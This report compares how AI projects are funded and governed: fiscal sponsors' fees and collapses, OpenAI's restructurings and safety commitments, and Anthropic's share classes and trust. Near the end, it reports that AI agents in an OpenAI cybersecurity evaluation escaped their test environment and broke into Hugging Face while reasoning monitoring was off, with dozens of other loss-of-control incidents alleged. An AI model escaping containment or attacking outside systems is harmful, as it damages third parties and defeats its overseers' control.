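Sponsors of open-source software charge fees in the same range. SPI charges 5 per cent, a long-standing practice that its board recorded in *Resolution 2023-12-07.jln.1* (2023). The Software Freedom Conservancy's *Fiscal Sponsorship Agreement* sets 10 per cent for most projects but says this generally does not cover all the work. Open Source Collective, which hosts more than 3,000 projects, also charges 10 per cent, according to Simply Secure's *Fiscal Sponsorship*. But it has the tax status of a trade association, so donors cannot deduct their gifts as charitable. NumFOCUS describes its services without giving a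 price.

The fee also depends on how much the sponsor does. Educopia's *Fiscal Sponsorship* lists fees of 15 per cent for Model A and 10 per cent for Model C for projects that join after June 2026. Model A costs more because the sponsor acts as employer and carries the legal risk.

Some charities sponsor AI safety projects. Ashgro, which houses such projects inside its own charity, typically charges 5 to 10 per cent, depending on the project's size, complexity and number of employees. Rethink Priorities' *Seeking Expressions of Interest* records that the research charity sponsored Apollo Research and Epoch, which studies trends in AI, in 2023. These sponsors know the field and its funders, but they look for work on safety, so a team that mainly wants to build AGI might not qualify.

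Besides its percentage fee, SPI keeps the interest on a project's unspent cash, which could come to more than the fee. If a donor paid the toddler project's US$3 million in advance, SPI would take a fee of US$150,000. At an assumed interest rate of 4 per cent, it would also earn roughly US$230,000 on the declining balance over four years. The project could avoid losing most of this interest by asking the donor to pay in instalments.

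### The toddler project with a sponsor

A sponsor's 10 per cent is not the same as a university's 10 per cent. The sponsor takes its share out of what comes in, while the university adds its charge to what the project spends. To have US$750,000 left after a 10 per cent fee, the toddler project would have to raise

750,000 ÷ (1 − 0.10) = about US$833,000

The fee is then US$83,000, or about 11 per cent of what the project spends.

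| Route | Money needed per year in US$ |
|---|---|
| Incubator, with no fee to anyone | 750,000 |
| University at 15% overhead | 760,000 |
| Sponsor at 5% | 789,000 |
| Sponsor at 10% | 833,000 |
| Sponsor at 15% | 882,000 |
| University at 50% overhead | 970,000 |

The university totals include an office, accounting and legal work, but the sponsored project still pays US$70,000 for its office. If the sponsor's services replaced the US$10,000 budgeted for accounting and legal work, the total at 10 per cent would fall to about US$822,000.

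A sponsor is much cheaper than a university that charges its full federal rate, but more expensive than one that accepts a foundation's 15 per cent rate. A sponsor that charges 10 per cent costs the same as a university with an overhead rate of about 27 per cent. The US$3 million that Goertzel and Yu asked for would last about three years and seven months with the sponsor if donors gave nothing more.

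Buying a lot of computing equipment favours a university, because universities exempt equipment from overhead while a sponsor normally charges its fee on all the money. A group that wants $1 million of servers must raise about $1.11 million through a sponsor that charges 10 per cent, but only $1 million at a university, if the university will provide the space and power. Universities do charge overhead on rented computing, so for that the sponsor is cheaper unless the university's rate is below about 11 per cent. A large project should also be able to negotiate a lower fee, since about half of the sponsors that charge a percentage use a sliding scale.

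### When a sponsor closes or loses the money

The Open Collective Foundation, a US charity, was sponsoring more than 600 groups when it announced on 28 February 2024 that it would dissolve. It had tripled in size since the start of the pandemic without building the systems to handle that growth, and its board decided it could not afford to fix the problem, as Strode (2024) explained in *Open Collective Foundation Dissolving Effective 12/31/2024*. The groups could accept donations for only 16 more days. They could employ staff until 30 June and spend or transfer money until 30 September, according to Strode's (2024) email to them, *Important update*.

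The foundation's contract also barred a group from having two sponsors at once. Open Collective, the separate company that ran the software, had planned a tool that would let groups collect donations through a new sponsor while the old one still held their balance. Open Collective's *Fiscal Host Transition* reports that it dropped the tool at the foundation's request. The closure was orderly, and groups had seven months to move their money. *An update from Open Collective Foundation's Board of Directors* (Acuay and Westdijk, 2024) reports that some groups moved or founded charities, but many had to stop work.

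Groups under the Federation of Neighborhood Centers in Philadelphia had less warning. On 27 August 2025 Lil' Filmmakers, a youth media group that should have had $170,000 with the federation, found that its staff had not been paid. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A nonprofit thought it had $170,000 in the bank* (2025), the federation had for years used some projects' money to cover others' spending, and its new chief executive froze payments to work out what was left. The federation's revenue had grown from $774,000 in 2019 to $4.76 million in 2023, while the balances it reported to projects were sometimes wrong or out of date.

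The federation ended its sponsorships that December. A review found that 24 groups had lost $426,000. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A Philly nonprofit lost $426,000 meant for small neighborhood organizations* (2026) reports that of the 104 projects on the federation's books late in the year, 34 had found a new sponsor or become independent, 39 had closed or were defunct, and 31 had yet to move. Some of those 39 may have been inactive before the collapse. A campaign by affected groups puts the damage at $720,000 across 62 organisations. Ones Up, a careers programme with a budget of about $800,000 (roughly the toddler project's yearly budget), closed for good, according to WHYY's *‘We have to save ourselves’*.

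The San Francisco Parks Alliance folded in June 2025 after admitting that it had spent millions of dollars of restricted money on its own running costs. More than 80 community groups said they had lost $1.7 million in total, according to KQED's *How a Trusted SF Nonprofit Unraveled and Took Millions With It* (2025). A programme director had warned the alliance's leaders about mixed funds years earlier. A few groups also lost their staff when the alliance, their legal employer, laid them off (KQED, *Ex-Leaders of Parks Alliance to Testify on Misuse of Millions*).

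None of these sponsors specialised in AI, and such failures are uncommon among the hundreds of US sponsors. But any sponsored project faces the same risk, because its balance is usually an entry in the sponsor's accounts rather than money in a separate bank account. The project can therefore look solvent after the cash has gone. Under Model C, a project can lose only the money that the sponsor has not yet paid out, while under Model A its whole balance and its staff's jobs are at risk. Donors can reduce the risk under either model by paying in smaller instalments, though this makes next year's salaries less certain.

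Open-source code would survive a sponsor's collapse better than the money would. The licence lets anyone copy the code and continue developing it, even if the sponsor owns the copyright. The project's name, domain and accounts with computing providers are harder to recover if they are in the sponsor's name.

### How a project leaves

A Model C project that leaves its sponsor already has its own staff, contracts and code, so it mainly needs to arrange what happens to the money the sponsor still holds. Leaving is more work under Model A. The project first needs to find another sponsor or set up its own charity. The old sponsor and the new organization then agree on a list of what will move, including the unspent money, copyrights, trademarks, contracts and debts. Funders may have to consent to the transfer of their grants, and the employees need new contracts.

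The sponsorship agreement gives a project the right to do all this. SPI lets a project leave at any time and will transfer its money to any US charity the project chooses, but some Philadelphia projects may have had contracts that tied them to the federation until a later date. Leaving can be slow even when the contract allows it. A cooking programme for teenagers ended its contract with the federation in January 2025, well before the freeze, but did not get its money back until May.

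An AGI team that starts under a sponsor and later forms a company to attract investors cannot normally take its remaining funds with it, because charitable money must stay in charitable use. The new company can use the open-source code on the same terms as anyone else, but it would have to pay the sponsor a fair price for the trademark or for exclusive rights.

### When a charity of its own costs less

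A sponsor's fee grows with the project's income, while many of a charity's running costs do not. Suppose that bookkeeping, payroll, audits, insurance, tax filings and part of a manager's time would cost an independent charity $60,000 a year. The fee reaches that amount when

yearly income = 60,000 ÷ fee rate

This is $600,000 a year at 10 per cent, $1.2 million at 5 per cent and $400,000 at 15 per cent. The $60,000 is an assumption, and a project with staff in several countries could easily spend more.

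On these figures, the toddler project would save about US$23,000 a year by leaving a 10 per cent sponsor, but it would lose money by leaving SPI. The saving would have to cover the legal work of founding the charity and, if the project ended after four years, of closing it. Ashgro advises that founding a charity is often not worth it for small or temporary projects. Ashgro has an interest in giving this advice because its income comes from sponsorship, but the figures support the advice for a project of this size.

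Sponsorship quickly becomes less attractive as a group's budget grows. At a 10 per cent fee, a group that raises $5 million a year would pay its sponsor $500,000, enough to hire several administrators of its own. It might also leave so that it can own its code and avoid exposure to other projects' debts. The founders would still answer to a board, but they could choose its first members.

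## A charity that controls a company: OpenAI from 2015 to 2026

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and several others announced OpenAI in December 2015 as a charity. It would be a research laboratory that developed AI for everyone's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and shared its work freely. OpenAI now makes ChatGPT, and the charity controls a company that was worth about $500 billion when it last restructured, in October 2025. OpenAI changed its legal form in 2019 and again in 2025. Both times it needed more capital than its existing form could raise, and the charity gave up some power or some of its claim on future profits to get that capital.

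| | 2015–2019 | 2019–2025 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Charity | Charity that controls a company with capped returns | Charity that controls a public benefit corporation |
| Main source of capital | Gifts | Investors who accepted a cap, above all Microsoft | Investors with ordinary shares |
| Charity's control | Complete | Managed the company through an entity it owned | Appoints the company's directors and can block unsafe releases |
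| Charity's claim on profits | Any surplus stayed in the charity | A small stake, plus everything above the caps | About 26% of the shares, plus a right to more |

### Gifts, 2015 to 2019

The founders announced $1 billion in pledges, but by OpenAI's later count the charity received only about $130 million. Musk gave about $38 million of this. The total was enough to fund Goertzel and Yu's toddler project more than forty times. But OpenAI trained large neural networks, and in 2017 its leaders concluded that they would need billions of dollars a year, mostly for computing. No donor was offering that much, and a charity can't raise money by selling shares.

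Musk and the other founders discussed adding a company but could not agree on who would run it. By OpenAI's account, Musk wanted to hold most of the shares, control the board and be chief executive, and later proposed merging OpenAI into his car company, Tesla. He left the board in February 2018.

### A company with capped returns, 2019 to 2025

In March 2019 OpenAI created a company controlled by the charity. Investors could buy stakes in it and employees could earn them, but the total payout on each stake was capped. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and OpenAI expected to offer lower multiples in later rounds. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July and had committed about $13 billion by 2023.

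The charity kept control because it owned the entity that managed the company. Its directors could dismiss the chief executive, hold back a model or turn down a profitable contract, and investors had no vote in choosing them. OpenAI warned investors in its legal papers to think of their money as something like a donation. The directors would also decide when OpenAI had reached AGI, which Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology did not cover.

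To see how the cap worked, suppose an investor put in $1 billion with a 100-fold cap and the stake grew to $300 billion:

investor's maximum = $1 billion × 100 = $100 billion

charity's part = $300 billion − $100 billion = $200 billion

With ordinary shares the investor keeps the whole $300 billion, and the charity gets only the gains on shares of its own.

Very few investments return 100 times their cost, so the cap would matter mainly if OpenAI built AGI and earned more than any company before it. Press reports in 2023 described a change that would raise the caps by 20 per cent a year from 2025. At that rate, a 100-fold cap would become a 619-fold cap after ten years, and the charity in the example would get nothing.

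### The dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023

On 17 November 2023 four of the charity's six directors (Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley, Helen Toner and Sutskever) dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him from the board, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company. Nobody had the legal authority to overrule them. Microsoft had no seat on the board and learned of the decision only shortly before the public did.

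But the staff could leave. Within three days, Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them, and more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to accept unless the directors resigned. Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman, signed it too. Employees also had money at stake because OpenAI was arranging for them to sell some of their holdings at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. Few buyers would have paid that for a company without its staff. Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's computing and had a licence to its existing models, so it could have continued much of the work with the same people.

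If the directors had held out, they might have kept full legal control of a company with few employees left. On 21 November they agreed to bring Altman back. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo stayed on the board. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair. The law firm WilmerHale then reviewed the episode for the new board. OpenAI reported in March 2024 that the old directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal, and he rejoined the board.

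The directors handled Altman's dismissal badly. They gave employees no examples of what he had concealed, and their first choice of interim chief executive, Mira Murati, soon sided with him. A board with a clearer case might have kept more of the staff, so the episode probably does not show that a charity cannot control a company whose staff and investors can leave. Still, employees with large stakes in a company's value have a strong reason to resist a board that puts that value at risk, however well the board explains itself.

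### From the 2024 plan to the 2025 restructuring

After the crisis, OpenAI began to explore structures that would weaken or end the charity's control, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. Investors were pressing for this too. In October 2024 they invested $6.6 billion on terms that reportedly let them ask for the money back if OpenAI did not convert within two years. In March 2025 the Japanese group SoftBank led a round of up to $40 billion, which could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. Investors had accepted caps on their returns in 2019, but the caps made it harder to raise sums this large.

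Under the plan OpenAI announced in December 2024, a public benefit corporation would have run the whole business, while the charity would have held some shares and spent money on health care, education and science. The charity would have had no more say over the company than any other minority shareholder. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a group of critics that includes lawyers from two advocacy organisations, puts the stake under discussion at about $30 billion, or between 9 and 19 per cent of the company.

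OpenAI could not carry out this plan on its own, because a charity's assets must be used for its charitable purpose and state attorneys general enforce that rule. Delaware had jurisdiction because OpenAI is incorporated there, and California because OpenAI operates and holds assets there. Delaware's attorney general acts for a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Kathy Jennings, the Delaware attorney general, opened a review on 9 October 2024 and hired her own lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to examine the deal. More than 60 nonprofits, labour groups and foundations formed a coalition, Eyes on OpenAI, to press for keeping the charity's assets in public use.

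In May 2025, after pressure from both attorneys general, OpenAI announced that the charity would keep control after all. In a letter that month to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, OpenAI (2025) still maintained that it was complying fully with its legal obligations and that many of its critics' arguments "collapse under a fair account of the facts".

The restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025. The charity became the OpenAI Foundation, and the company became OpenAI Group PBC. OpenAI's *Our structure* gives the division of the shares:

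- the Foundation has 26 per cent, worth about $130 billion at the time;
- Microsoft has roughly 27 per cent;
- other investors and current and former employees have the remaining 47 per cent.

Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft gave up its position as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and that OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure computing services. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until someone verifies that OpenAI has reached AGI, whichever comes first. Its rights to the models no longer end when OpenAI reaches AGI. Not For Private Gain criticizes this change in particular, because OpenAI had once reserved AGI for the charity to govern and could have chosen not to sell it.

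### What the charity gained and lost by giving up the caps

Under the caps, the charity owned only about 2 per cent of the company, according to 2023 press reports, and would have received more only after investors had received their maximum. It now owns about a quarter and gains from any growth. Whether that was a good exchange for the charity depends on how much OpenAI eventually earns and on the combined size of the caps, which OpenAI has not disclosed.

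Suppose the caps add up to $1 trillion. The table leaves out the charity's old 2 per cent stake and any shares the company issues later.

| Total value to share out | Charity's part under the caps | Charity's part with 26% of ordinary shares |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | 0 | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | 0 | $260 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

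The two arrangements are worth the same to the charity when V − 1 = 0.26V, with V in trillions of dollars, which puts the break-even point at about $1.35 trillion. If the caps actually total twice as much, the break-even point doubles too. The charity therefore does better with ordinary shares if OpenAI becomes merely one of the world's largest companies, but far worse if AGI brings the extreme profits that the caps were meant to capture.

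OpenAI addresses this loss with a warrant that gives the Foundation additional shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The higher the price, the more shares the Foundation receives. If the total number of shares stayed the same, a tenfold rise from October 2025 would value the company at about $5 trillion. OpenAI promises "significant additional equity" but has not published the formula, so outsiders cannot calculate how much of the $2.7 trillion loss in the last row the warrant might recover.

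Not For Private Gain also raises the concern that the warrant rewards speed and might bias the charity's directors against delaying a model. The risk seems minor for a delay of a few weeks, because the warrant depends on the share price in 2040. It would be more serious if the directors believed that a delay would make OpenAI lose its lead permanently.

Taylor (2025) defends the exchange in *Built to benefit everyone*, arguing that the charity now has a direct path to large resources before AGI arrives. This argument has some merit because profits above the caps might have come only after AGI had changed the economy, while the Foundation can use its shares now to pay for medical research or work on AI risks.

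### Class N shares and the power to choose directors

The Foundation's 26 per cent consists of ordinary shares like Microsoft's. Its control comes from separate Class N shares, which only the Foundation holds. These give it the sole right to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them at any time. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, notes that the Foundation could sell all of its ordinary shares and still control the board. Issuing new shares would not reduce this control either, although it would dilute the Foundation's stake. If new investors bought 10 per cent of the enlarged company, the stake would fall from 26 to 23.4 per cent.

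The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to:

- change its stated mission or its governance guidelines;
- sell itself or its main assets;
- issue more Class N shares, or create most kinds of new shares that can vote in elections for directors;
- change its charter or bylaws in a way that harms the Class N shares in particular.

Shareholders other than the Foundation can also remove a director by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, according to Not For Private Gain. If each share carries one vote, these shareholders had 74 per cent of the votes in October 2025, so holders of about nine-tenths of those votes would have had to agree. That would be difficult, and the Foundation would pick the replacements. But removal becomes easier as the Foundation's stake shrinks, and the possibility of it may make directors more careful not to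 anger investors.

Nobody can take the Class N shares from the Foundation, but its own board can give them up. The Foundation must give California at least 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control or to a charter amendment that weakens the shares. This gives the attorney general time to go to court but no veto. At the closing, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so almost the same people would be deciding for both organizations.

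### The safety terms agreed with the attorneys general

Jennings and Bonta agreed not to oppose the restructuring in return for about 20 commitments, most of them the same in both states. In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI agreed that the company's directors must consider only the mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and ignore "the pecuniary interests of stockholders". This rule applies only to safety and security matters.

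If a three-month delay would make a new model safer but cost $5 billion in sales, the directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation could weigh the lost sales against the risk. OpenAI's directors are not allowed to consider the shareholders' loss in such a safety decision. They can still balance profit against the mission when they decide on prices, lobbying or which customers to serve, whereas the 2019 structure put the mission first in every decision.

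The Safety and Security Committee, part of the Foundation's board, oversees how the company develops and releases models. It can require extra safeguards or stop a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair is Zico Kolter, a professor of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University. He cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend all its meetings and receives the same information as its directors. The company must give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff, technology and other support the Foundation reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.

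Other terms concern oversight of OpenAI. A majority of the company's directors must be independent, but the board itself decides who qualifies. The company must publish an annual report on its progress towards the mission, and its senior managers must be available to meet California officials every quarter. Neither side can end the California agreement without the other's written consent, and any dispute goes to the San Francisco Superior Court.

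These terms are much stronger than anything in the December 2024 plan, but they are vague because the memorandum does not define "safety and security". The phrase would surely cover a decision to cut spending on tests, but it might not cover a decision to train a larger model or to rent computing in a country with weak laws. The committee's approval right depends on a contract between the Foundation and the company, and OpenAI has not published that contract or the 2024 board resolution that set out the committee's powers.

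### Whether the charity uses its control

Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the charity's control "illusory" when the deal closed, because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The 2023 dismissal complicates the argument for both sides, since the charity did try to impose its judgement but failed.

Better evidence came in May 2026, when Kolter testified at the trial of a lawsuit brought by Musk. He said his committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, had caused other delays by asking for more information, and had met no resistance. OpenAI has not disclosed which models were delayed or for how long, but the testimony still counts against the claim that the control exists only on paper. Delaying a model is much easier than dismissing a chief executive, because it does not give hundreds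 of employees a reason to leave.

The committee faced a harder test in July 2026, when AI agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain (2026) suggests that staff might have prevented this had they made different decisions. On 27 June OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that there was no need to stop it. After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later. The software that monitors models' written reasoning was not running on these evaluations. OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing its investigation, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee had heard about the earlier warning signs.

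Not For Private Gain checked OpenAI's record on 20 commitments at the start of September 2026. It found OpenAI compliant on five and presumed compliance on another eight, for which there was little public evidence either way. It judged three potentially broken:

- the rule that only the mission counts on safety matters;
- the duty to give the Foundation enough staff and support;
- the requirement for a majority of independent directors.

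The remaining four were partly met, hard to judge from outside or not yet due. The scorecard reflects the views of a group that opposed the restructuring. Its most useful finding is that the Foundation had hired people to give grants, but there was no public sign that it had hired anyone to help the committee supervise the company. The committee's members are part-time directors.

In September Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI, joined the Foundation's board and the committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level. He asked outsiders to judge OpenAI by behaviour and results they can verify.

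### Musk's lawsuit

Musk, who had by then founded a rival company, xAI, first sued OpenAI in early 2024, withdrew that case and filed a new one in federal court in August. His main claim was breach of charitable trust. The law may treat money accepted for a stated charitable purpose as a trust, which the recipient must use for that purpose. Musk argued that Altman and Brockman had taken his roughly $38 million for a charity to serve the public, then used it to build a company that made them and Microsoft rich. OpenAI replied that Musk had supported adding a company in 2017, provided he controlled it, and that he was now trying to hold back a competitor.

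This was an unusual claim for a donor to bring to trial. A donor normally cannot sue over how a charity uses the money, because that is the attorney general's job. If Musk had won, large donors to other projects could have tried the same argument whenever a charity changed its structure.

*Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) puts the amount at stake at $150 billion. On 18 May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late. The legal time limit runs from when a claimant knew, or should have known, of the alleged wrong. OpenAI had announced its capped-profit company in March 2019, more than five years before the federal suit, though Musk maintained that he understood what had happened only much later.

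The jury therefore never decided whether OpenAI had broken a promise to its donors. If an appeals court disagreed about the deadline, another court would still have to settle that question. A donor who thinks a new company breaks the terms of a gift has to object when the company appears. A written grant agreement would also be far easier to enforce than memories and emails about what the founders meant in 2015.

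### The Foundation's money and the planned share listing

At the end of 2025, the Foundation's holdings in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Shares made up $140.2 billion of this, and rights to shares, presumably the warrant, made up $26.8 billion. Its 2025 grants totaled about $41 million, roughly one dollar for every $4,000 it held.

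The comparison is a little unfair, because the Foundation had received its shares only two months earlier and shares in a private company are hard to sell. In March 2026 it announced plans to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. US law requires private foundations to pay out 5 per cent of their assets each year, which for the Foundation would be about $8.4 billion. This minimum does not apply because the Foundation still qualifies as a public charity, for reasons Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* If it were a private foundation, it would probably also exceed the strict limits on how much of a business such foundations may own.

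OpenAI has filed the first papers to sell shares on the stock market. By September 2026 the press expected a listing in 2027 or sooner, and Bracy mentions a possible value of up to $1 trillion. A listing would give the company another source of capital and make it easier for the Foundation to sell shares and pay for grants.

The listing would also bring in shareholders who never agreed to the original bargain. They could not elect the directors, who must ignore shareholders' financial interests on safety. Bracy's coalition, Eyes on OpenAI, has asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator, to make OpenAI spell out these risks. Not For Private Gain has the opposite concern, that OpenAI might weaken the charity's rights to make the shares more attractive. It wants the company to confirm that the Class N shares and the safety committee's contract will survive the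 listing. Under the 2025 terms, the company already needs the Foundation's approval for changes that would hurt the Class N shares.

### California's lawsuit of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 California Attorney General Bonta sued both the Foundation and the company over the Hugging Face attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and misled the public about its safeguards. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to provide details of all the incidents.

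OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri objected that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He added that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports on the attack and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

Bonta based the case on California's laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance, meaning conduct that endangers the community. He could have brought such a case against a company that no charity controls. His choice of these laws may mean that the 2025 safety terms are hard to enforce, or it may only mean that a nuisance claim is easier to prove, since the state does not have to show what the directors were thinking when they made each decision.

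The allegations also relate to the 2025 agreement. Bonta accuses OpenAI of putting growth ahead of safety, which the mission-only rule forbids. He also accuses it of answering his subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages, although under the agreement its managers were supposed to keep his office informed through regular meetings.

Bonta wants a judge to order changes in how OpenAI works, impose penalties and make it give up any profits from the practices he describes. Because the Foundation is a defendant too, some of that money could come from assets it holds for charity.

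## Companies with a public purpose: benefit-corporation law, trusts and founder shares

OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations, but no charity controls Anthropic. Its founders, its employees and an independent trust hold special classes of shares that divide power over the company, and since November 2026 the public has been able to buy ordinary shares. Delaware law lets the directors of such a company put its purpose ahead of profit but seldom forces them to, so whether they do depends largely on who elects them.

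### What directors of an ordinary company owe shareholders

Directors of a Delaware company must inform themselves before they decide (the duty of care) and put the company's interests before their own (the duty of loyalty). If they meet both duties, judges rarely second-guess their business decisions. A board can spend a year on safety tests or publish a model's weights, as long as it can connect the decision to the company's long-term value.

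In 2010 a Delaware court held that directors of a for-profit company cannot pursue a policy that openly rejects making money for shareholders. It ruled against the founders of Craigslist, who had adopted a defence against their minority shareholder eBay because they wanted the site to remain a community service after their deaths.

Directors have the least freedom when they sell control of the company for cash, because they must then seek the best price. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis says Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing Elon Musk's offer, even if they had thought him unfit to run a public forum, because it was so far above their advisers' valuation. The board of an AI company could face a similar offer from a buyer it considers reckless.

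### What a public benefit corporation changes

Delaware has allowed public benefit corporations since 2013. Such a company's charter names a specific public benefit, and its directors must balance that benefit against shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people its conduct materially affects. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the US stock market regulator requires before a public share sale, describes the company's purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, a purpose that does not include open release.

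The law does not set how much weight directors must give each interest. They may therefore delay a profitable model to make it safer, or release it as it is, provided they are well informed, have no conflict of interest and reach a decision that some person of sound judgement could approve. Under this law, the Twitter directors Gadinis discusses would have had a much stronger case for refusing Musk's offer, but they would not have been obliged to refuse it.

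Reporting requirements are light. At least every two years, the company must tell its shareholders what it has done for the public benefit and how it measures success, but it chooses the measures itself. It does not have to publish the report or have an outsider check it unless its charter requires it to.

Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and they must together own at least 2 per cent of the shares. For a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2 per cent. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* gives as expected for Anthropic's listing, 2 per cent would cost $30 billion. Now that the shares are listed, the lower limit applies. At a price of $97, this comes to

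2,000,000 ÷ 97 = about 20,600 shares

A pension fund or a wealthy critic could buy that many shares within hours. But someone harmed by an unsafe model cannot sue under this rule without buying shares, though they may have other legal claims.

A public benefit corporation can drop that status by changing its charter. The directors must propose the change, and holders of a majority of the voting power must approve it. Delaware required two-thirds until 2020, and a company can still write a higher threshold into its charter. An existing company can also adopt the status, as the software company Veeva did in 2021, eight years after it listed its shares.

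Musk set up his AI company xAI in 2023 as a benefit corporation under Nevada's version of the law, but xAI later dropped the status without announcing it. CNBC reported in August 2025 that, according to state records, the status had ended by 9 May 2024. Musk's first lawsuit against OpenAI, which accused it of abandoning its charitable mission, was still in progress then. A charity could not have made the same change so easily, as OpenAI found when two attorneys general reviewed its plans.

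### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026. The company had sold them for $83 each in its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, and they opened at $111.50 (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). They closed that day at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The offering raised $81.3 billion, the most of any IPO, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*.

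The buyers received Class A shares, one of five classes of common stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, but together at most 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
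| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of the other directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Anthropic created Class F shares because its founders own too little of the company to control it with ordinary votes. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, owns about 2 per cent. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each founder has about 240 million Class A shares. The seven founders together hold roughly a tenth of the company.

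At many technology companies, founders hold shares with ten votes each and lose influence as they sell those shares or as the company issues more stock. Anthropic's Class F shares, by contrast, always carry 50.1 per cent of the general vote, however many Class A shares there are. The founders can therefore give away nearly all their wealth without losing control, and each has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their Anthropic shares.

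A majority of the founders decides how to vote the Class F share. If they cannot agree, its votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. KSL reports that the board would then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which would make it harder for a new majority shareholder to take over quickly.

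Anthropic has also put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5 per cent of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund. The shares were worth about $82 billion at the first day's closing price but carry no ordinary votes. Anthropic separates charitable money from control, while the OpenAI Foundation has both. The Trust's single share has no claim on profits, so the Trust gains nothing if the share price rises.

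### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust to keep the company's directors from answering only to investors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original plan for the Trust to elect a growing number of directors over time. The Trust now has the right to elect a majority, which is four of the seven directors according to *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026). The founders' shareholding normally determines who fills the other seats.

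The Trust has five seats for trustees, four of them filled at the time of the October filing:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs it and runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative;
- Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank;
- Ben Bernanke, former chairman of the Federal Reserve;
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose their own successors in consultation with the company, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). Their terms last one year (loops, 2026). Anthropic intends the Trust to include expertise in AI safety, but none of the four trustees is known mainly for work on it. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) similarly describes the Trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

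Bilanz reports that the Trust can stop company decisions. But Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the registration statement denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy, so the Trust would normally have to act through the directors it elects. The trustees can also advise the company, but if it ignores their advice, their main remedy is to replace directors.

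### How founders and employees can overrule the Trust

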